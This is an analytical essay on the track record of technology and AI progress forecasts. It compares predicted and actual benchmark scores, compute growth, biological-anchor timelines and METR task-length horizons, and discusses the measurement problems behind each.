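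Forecasters who use trends also make judgements. *The structure of technological learning* examines experience curves for electrolysers, where a modeller must decide whether all manufacturers learn from one another or each region learns separately. Both choices are defensible, but they give substantially different costs even when the percentage fall per doubling is the same. The forecaster also chooses the unit, the start of the record and the technologies to compare. The back-tests fix these choices in advance, but a forecaster who favours a conclusion can adjust them until the curve supports it.

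### Can the data reveal a coming break?

Trend forecasts fail worst when the trend breaks, and breaks are hard to anticipate. The clock speed of Intel's fastest PC chip did not rise at all in 1996, then rose by half in 1997. In 2003 it rose by only 5 percent, which looked much like the 1996 slowdown, but this time rapid growth did not return.

A statistician watching only clock speeds would have noticed the stall years after Intel's engineers did. Suppose the statistician made a forecast at the end of 2003, using the random-walk formula, and checked it every December. PC chips reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and then stopped getting faster in clock speed. With θ at 0.63, that speed does not fall below the forecast's 95 percent range until 2009, and even with independent shocks it does not do so until 2007. Intel's engineers recognised in 2004 that heat had stopped them, because they knew why speeds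 had been rising and could see the cause disappearing.

Forecasters who understand the causes of a trend also raise false alarms about its limits. Chip designers got past several supposed limits before heat stopped them, and the cost of solar power fell below the minimums that modellers had assumed. A forecaster who takes every warning of a physical limit seriously will miss many years of further progress, although ignoring all such warnings eventually leads to errors such as extrapolating processor speeds to 155 GHz.

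Growth sometimes speeds up, and this too is easier to see afterwards. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, used a statistical test and many years of later launches to date the start of faster progress to about 2010. In its central scenario, the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The scenario assumes that the faster learning since about 2010 will last, just as forecasters in 2001 assumed that the faster clock growth of the late 1990s would.

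One possible remedy is to fit an S-curve, which allows for a slowdown from the start. A standard version is the logistic curve:

level at time *t* = ceiling ÷ (1 + *e*^(−growth rate × (*t* − midpoint)))

Long before its midpoint, a sigmoid curve is almost identical to exponential growth. Early data contain hardly any information about the ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings pass through nearly the same points. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that these curves usually can't predict the future as well as they appear to.

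Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy forecasting, also finds that standard fitting methods tend to put the curve's ceiling too low. This bias can persist even when the data cover 30 percent of the curve, and the estimates vary widely. Noisier data make the bias in such fits worse, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). Someone who fits an S-curve to guard against over-prediction may therefore under-predict, because a random dip in growth looks like the start of the levelling-off.

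Wagenvoort deals with this by using data from other technologies. He compiled 120 historical growth records and found that they tend to follow the same lopsided S-shape. With that shape as a starting assumption, he forecasts that solar panels will supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours in 2050, roughly as much useful energy as the world consumes today. The 90 percent range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a factor of 36, so even with 120 earlier cases he can't say with confidence when solar growth will level off.

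## Forecasts of AI test scores compared with the results

Recent AI forecasts are the most direct evidence on whether today's forecasters under-predict technical change. Many predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these scores can't exceed 100 percent, so forecasters don't have to guess where they will level off.

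This ceiling makes a miss harder to measure. A model that scores 50 percent can double its score only once, however much it improves. A fairer measure uses the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one:

signed error = log₂(odds of the outcome ÷ odds of the forecast)

Suppose a forecaster expects the best model to score 50 percent, or one right answer for each wrong one. If the model scores 80 percent, it gets four right for each wrong one. That ratio is four times the forecast, so the error is +2 doublings.

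### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI programs would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two tested how well programs recognise actions in videos and classify images that someone has altered slightly to mislead them.

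| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +2.8 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.6 |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.2 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.3 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent as early as 2025, but scores passed that mark in 2022.

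The size of the MATH error depends on a coincidence. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the forecasts had come due one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, with an error of about −1.

The forecasters nevertheless underestimated the scores. In 2021 they forecast 21 percent on MATH for 2023, and the best score was 69.6 percent (+3.1). For 2025 they forecast 52 percent. By the start of that year the best score was already 94.8 percent (+4.1), according to Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The last Metaculus forecast on that question was 95 percent, but people could revise their answers until it closed, so its accuracy is little evidence of what they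 had expected in 2021.

The contest had weaknesses. The average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark for four years of forecasts, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt therefore also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3 percent even by 2026.

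In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

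Steinhardt had also predicted where the gains would come from. He got most of the sources right but forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. Hallway conversations had earlier led him to suspect that AI experts were even more cautious than Hypermind's forecasters. After the second round, he thought that experts could forecast well when they had to write down numbers and had some reason to get them right. He also noted that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better than average, and that he had tested himself on only two questions.

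*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar lesson from the contest. It recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecasters should get more weight on longer-term questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments). According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that helped others forecast better.

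By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
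| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecast is not necessarily wrong because it gave a low probability to what happened. Events that a good forecaster gives a 9 percent chance should happen about one time in eleven, and a few such surprises are normal among 38 questions. The probability alone also does not show whether a score was surprisingly low or surprisingly high, but here all the surprises were high.

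Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they were independent. If the three test scores were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the chance of all three results together would be 2.3 percent on the experts' forecasts and 0.13 percent on the superforecasters'. But all three tests measure language models, and a better model tends to score higher on each. If one advance had decided all three results, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 21.4 percent for the experts and 7.2 percent for the superforecasters. The actual joint probability for each group is somewhere between these extremes. The superforecasters were probably too cautious, while the experts may have been too cautious or a little unlucky.

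The Olympiad result needs separate treatment because the question asked for a year. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so the timing errors were −5 and −10 years, both large under-predictions. However, the question was among the 38 only because AI won gold early. If AI had been on course to win in 2045, the question would still have been open in 2025, and nobody could have counted it as an over-prediction.

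Some superforecasters may not have seen recent news. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament they gave only about a 5 percent chance that MATH scores would pass 55 percent by 2024. Minerva had reached 50.3 percent around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in the later stage.

The same participants greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. They forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air in 2024, and how much hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost that year.

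| Question for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removed (million tonnes a year) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 | −5.9 and −5.0 |
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 | −1.1 and −0.7 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups' scores were nearly identical. Predicting faster progress in every technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate technology forecasts worse. These forecasts came from one tournament and covered only about two years.

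Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it could beat the rule that continued the trend.

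### The expert panel on coding and mathematics

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The error for 2026 is therefore at least +1.6, and the score expected by the end of 2030 was reached about five years early.

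But the set contained only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct solutions. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the top four models had solved one problem each at the time of the survey. Together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, a smaller advance than the jump in the record suggests. Luck also matters with so few problems. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each one would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The question was about the best score by any model, so one lucky result can set the record, and unlucky results don't offset it.

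In another LEAP forecast, made in 2025, 23 percent of the experts predicted that models would solve nearly all of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. High scores could show before then that the other experts were too cautious, but the 23 percent can't be shown to be too optimistic until the deadline passes.

Early results are therefore biased towards the view that people under-predict. The LEAP questions answered so far will include too many under-predictions, just as the Olympiad question entered the tournament's results only because AI won gold early.

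Critics have also objected to how the institute worded and reported some LEAP questions. In one, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of panellists would choose each as the closest match to reality in 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that 23 percent of panellists would choose that scenario and the majority would choose another would give the same answer, so the figure can't be scored as a probability. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

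A second dispute was about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replied that many of them expected an early win for reasons unrelated to the AI systems' skill: the human score dates from 2024, many questions concern data such as weather and share prices, and developers can enter many systems until one gets lucky. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the argument.

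The Forecasting Research Institute later announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. It based this partly on preliminary rankings that cover only the data questions. Parity falls short of beating the superforecasters, but it suggests that even their date of 2028 may have been too late.

### The survey of December 2024

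A survey whose main questions all came due on the same day gives a more complete set of results. The website AI Digest ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
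|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.8 |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.5 |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.8 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.9 |

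A score of 1 on RE-Bench means matching a strong human solution, so scores can exceed 1. The errors for RE-Bench and revenue are measured in doublings of the score or revenue itself, while the other errors are measured in doublings of the odds.

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The average error was +0.3. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by some of the survey's organisers, describes the group as about right on benchmarks. That is fair, although the OSWorld forecast looked closer before Epoch AI corrected the 66.3 percent outcome it first published in its review.

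OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). OpenAI's reported scores raised the record from 2 to 24 percent on FrontierMath and from 55 to about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who answered after the announcement had a much easier task.

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. For Cybench, some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. The companies published them anyway, so the second group had misjudged what companies would report, but not necessarily what models could do.

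Revenue was the clearest under-prediction. Part of the error came from the survey, whose starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct total would have given $19.2 billion, which is still too low by 0.7 doublings.

The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

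Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of forecasters. People who expect such rapid change might be especially unlikely to under-predict benchmark scores. However, respondents who expected these machines later were just as accurate about 2025, so the group's unusual long-term views may not have affected its short-term forecasts much.

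The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third among the respondents. Reviewing her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged herself "somewhat too bullish" on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion (+0.8). Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she had answered a week before OpenAI announced o3. She noted that her errors were the opposite of what conventional wisdom predicts, which is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful the models will be.

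### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra named ten tasks she thought AI could not yet do. She gave five about an 80 percent chance of becoming possible by the end of the year and the other five about 20 percent. She checked these forecasts in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and it had solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably also produce a simple story game from a short prompt. Among the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper was borderline, because AI systems had proved new results but might not be able to explain them well enough. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests, and she found no clear example of one planning a child's birthday party.

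Cotra's probabilities imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). If these successes were spread evenly, about three would have come by mid-August. The actual number was three or four, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The count is consistent with that estimate, but also with her forecasts having been accurate. She based the estimate largely on mathematics, where she thought progress was well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She also relied on two AI models for much of the scoring. When their assessments of the birthday party differed, she leaned towards the less favourable one.

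### Broader lists of milestones

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, has a longer record of forecasts. In 2016 it asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences to predict when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the answers and noted that the experts expected many of the milestones within the next decade, so the results would later show how reliable their forecasts were.

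Some of those dates were too early. The median respondent expected programs to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds by 2019, and robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. Neither happened on time. Others were too late. The respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but language models could do this by about 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. If we accept that result, the timing error is −25 years.

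Selected examples from the list could support either side, so a full count is better. The experts' median dates implied that about nine of the milestones should have arrived by early 2023, and one reader counted ten that had. Moving all the dates substantially earlier or later would have made the forecasts less accurate, so the experts showed no clear bias over the first six or seven years. The Putnam result came after that count, and adding it alone would skew the count towards early arrivals, because a milestone forecast for 2050 cannot yet be late.

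The survey has its own selection problem. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 21 percent of the researchers AI Impacts approached in 2016 replied, and 17 percent did when it repeated the survey in 2022. Only about 6 percent of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so a change in the average answer may reflect different respondents as well as changed minds. Respondents to a further round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave AI an even chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, such as building a payment website from scratch, but those forecasts are not yet due.

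*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed Metaculus forecasts on a varied set of questions, commissioned in 2019 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It found no evidence that, over the questions as a whole, forecasters expected too much or too little progress. When they did expect too much, they tended to miss badly. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although well-calibrated forecasts would have four times as many outcomes in the second range as in the first. These misses are much less well known than those on MATH and MMLU, where forecasters expected too little progress.

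### Whether benchmarks measure general progress

The benchmark results are only partly independent of one another. Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all rose as companies built better language models. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, which include FrontierMath and OSWorld, also tend to rise together. Five under-predictions on such tests may therefore reflect one unexpected advance, much as the forecasts of clock speed reflected one burst of growth and one halt.

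Researchers also choose benchmarks that current models do badly on, because a test that models have already mastered is useless for comparing them. When Steinhardt commissioned his forecasts, the best model got 6.9 percent on MATH, and the researchers who built the test had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got larger. A new test has had little time to attract effort, so the first trend on it may show how fast scores rise when hardly anyone is trying to raise them, though a forecaster could reasonably take it as a sign of slow progress.

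Once a test becomes well known, companies train their models to do well on it. Some respondents to the 2025 survey gave this as their reason for expecting high scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise that score. A forecast of scores on a well-known test is therefore partly a forecast of how hard companies will work on it. Progress may be slower on tasks that nobody has turned into a test. Cotra warned that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks favour AI. Customers paid far more for these models than even optimists had forecast, which suggests that progress was not limited to tests, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many people have heard of the product.

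The rules for a test also affect the result. The MATH forecasts were for models working without a calculator. A version of GPT-4 without one set the record of 69.6 percent in June 2023. Later that year, a version that could write and run its own programs reached 84.3 percent. That result came too late for Steinhardt's forecast and would not have counted anyway, because a program can solve some of the problems by trying every possible answer.

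Some questions have wrong answers or faulty marking, which lowers the highest score a model can legitimately reach. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the 2025 survey on which the group's median forecast, 88 percent, was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score only about 84 percent, unless it guessed what the faulty tests required or had seen the answers in training.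 The faulty tests, rather than an overestimate of the models' ability, may therefore explain why the forecast was too high.

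## Long-range AI forecasts built on computing power and task length

AI models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, so test scores are little help for forecasting decades ahead. Forecasters who want to know when AI will match people at most kinds of work instead extrapolate trends in quantities with no upper limit, as chipmakers once did with clock speed. They have mostly relied on the computing power used to train a model and the length of the tasks it can complete.

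### Computing power doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much arithmetic went into the largest training runs from 2012 onwards. (Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers improve.) Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. The two methods agreed to within 10 percent for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017, used about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet. On the best-fitting trend line, the computing used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months.

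OpenAI gave no figure for a later year. It wrote that the trend might continue for several more years, and that being confident it would stop in the short term would be a mistake. It expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, and physics to limit their efficiency. But it thought that "absolute limits remain far away", because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

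Computing use that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold a year. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost of the largest training run would rise about eightfold a year, from $5 million in 2018 to $1 trillion in about 2024. Within two months of the trend's publication, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

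The trend ended almost immediately. The largest known training run in mid-2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used at most about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. If computing had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have doubled nine times by then, so the signed error was about −8. Extending the clock-speed trend from 2003 took ten years to produce an error of −5.0.

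Growth later resumed at a slower pace. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, and more recently put growth at 3.6-fold a year, or a doubling every six and a half months, which is still several times faster than Moore's law.

Anyone who treated the 2018 trend as a forecast greatly over-predicted computing power. Yet in the following years AI models beat most forecasts of their scores in mathematics and general knowledge. An error in predicting computing power is little guide to AI's progress unless the forecaster also knows how much each unit of computing achieves. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's data could equally be evidence that advanced AI was further away than people thought. If AI had needed 300,000 times as much computing to make its progress in the years the data covered, the next step of the same size might be unaffordable.

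### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, whose shorter-range forecasts did fairly well, tried to connect computing power to the arrival of transformative AI. Her report, known as "biological anchors", estimated when anyone could afford to train such a system. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes transformative AI as AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

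Cotra first estimated how much computing the human brain does, then how much it would take to train a model of similar capacity. The training estimate depends on whether the model must learn from tasks that last seconds or years, so she used several versions. She also included an estimate based on all the computing that animal brains have done in the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of these anchors and calculated when "effective computing" would reach it. Effective computing is the arithmetic available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that needs half as many operations counts as a doubling. In simplified form,

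years to wait = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Her median date was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her growth rates and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model with the rates Epoch AI later measured. It relies on a review by John Crox.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured | Signed error per year |
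|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | +0.4 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | +1.2 |
| Effective computing | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | +1.6 |

The figure of 2.8 follows from the other two forecasts. About three quarters of the error comes from algorithms. Closing the roughly trillionfold gap would take about 22 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was later than this arithmetic suggests, partly because her model let growth in spending slow down. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the resulting date was 2030.

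Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate to 1.3-fold because researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test like AlexNet's but could not yet practise on transformative AI. The adjustment moved her estimate further from the actual rate, but it explains only about a third of the error in this row. Later research found that efficiency improves far more slowly on tasks that have become easy, as matching AlexNet had.

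This is a large under-prediction by a careful forecaster. As with the 1989 forecast of clock speed, the growth rate was reasonable on past data, but growth then sped up or had already done so unnoticed. However, only the growth rates have been tested. Nobody has built transformative AI, so Astral Codex Ten's claim that the date is twenty years too late is based on comparing one forecast with newer ones. Epoch's rate for algorithms is also an estimate, and if the companies with the best algorithms also used the most computing, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

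Cotra's critics were partly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make them irrelevant. That new kind of AI has not appeared, but he also argued that Cotra's date was too late because progress could come either by the route she modelled or by a new one, and most forecasters now agree that the date was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended on a few guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher writing about two years after the report, noted that Cotra had entered single values for quantities she was very unsure about, which made the range of dates too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as forecasters now typically expect.

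### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what models can do on a scale of human working time. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

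chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*s*)

where *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task is as long as the horizon, the chance is one half, so this is called the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80 percent chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two horizons imply an *s* of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 about a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

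METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon, often misread as the time a model can work alone, refers to how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish much faster. The chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks on average, but it varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who knows the code might need far less. The tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, which much paid work lacks.

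### Seven months, four months or 89 days

In its first paper on the subject, from March 2025, METR found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and got 89 days for the period since 2024. In May the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave about four months.

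Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3, doubling every four months by 8, and doubling every 89 days by 17. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the seven-month rate, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about three hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12, an error of +2.0. The rule that did well in back-tests on costs therefore under-predicted progress here, as it did for solar power.

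Some specialists overestimated progress over the same period. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell short of that by 1.8 doublings. Six months later, the record was well past eight hours.

Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing a task's difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This could have made progress look too fast while models were crossing that range, but it can't explain the rise in time horizons from one hour to twelve, which happened entirely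 above it.

### Why the highest values are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks left. The January revision had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of them.

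A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours and *s* is 0.8. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of them has a horizon of about 13 hours, while one that succeeds on 70 percent, or three more tasks, has a horizon of 23 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more, as METR (2026) acknowledged in March after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

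The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these estimates. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the growth rate as well.

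METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

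The tasks AI can complete inside AI companies are much shorter than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's workers may take up to ten times as long as an insider, which would explain part of the gap but still leave a three- or fourfold difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, people who extrapolate the benchmark will over-predict how much work AI can take over, even if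 they predict the benchmark correctly.

### The expert panel's forecasts of task length

The LEAP panel, whose forecasts for coding problems were too low, also forecast METR's 80 percent horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, for the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

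On 8 May METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The public's forecast for December was already too low, and the other two forecasts were less than 0.2 doublings above the new record with more than seven months left. The experts' forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or a doubling about every seven months. In effect, they had extended the long-run trend and ignored the faster recent one, which would have given more than six hours.

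The size of the experts' error will depend on models that METR's old tasks could not measure well. Naam's ratios imply 80 percent horizons of about six to nine hours for newer models. If those estimates are right, the experts' error is already between +0.9 and +1.4. However, the estimates were converted from other test scores rather than measured on long tasks.

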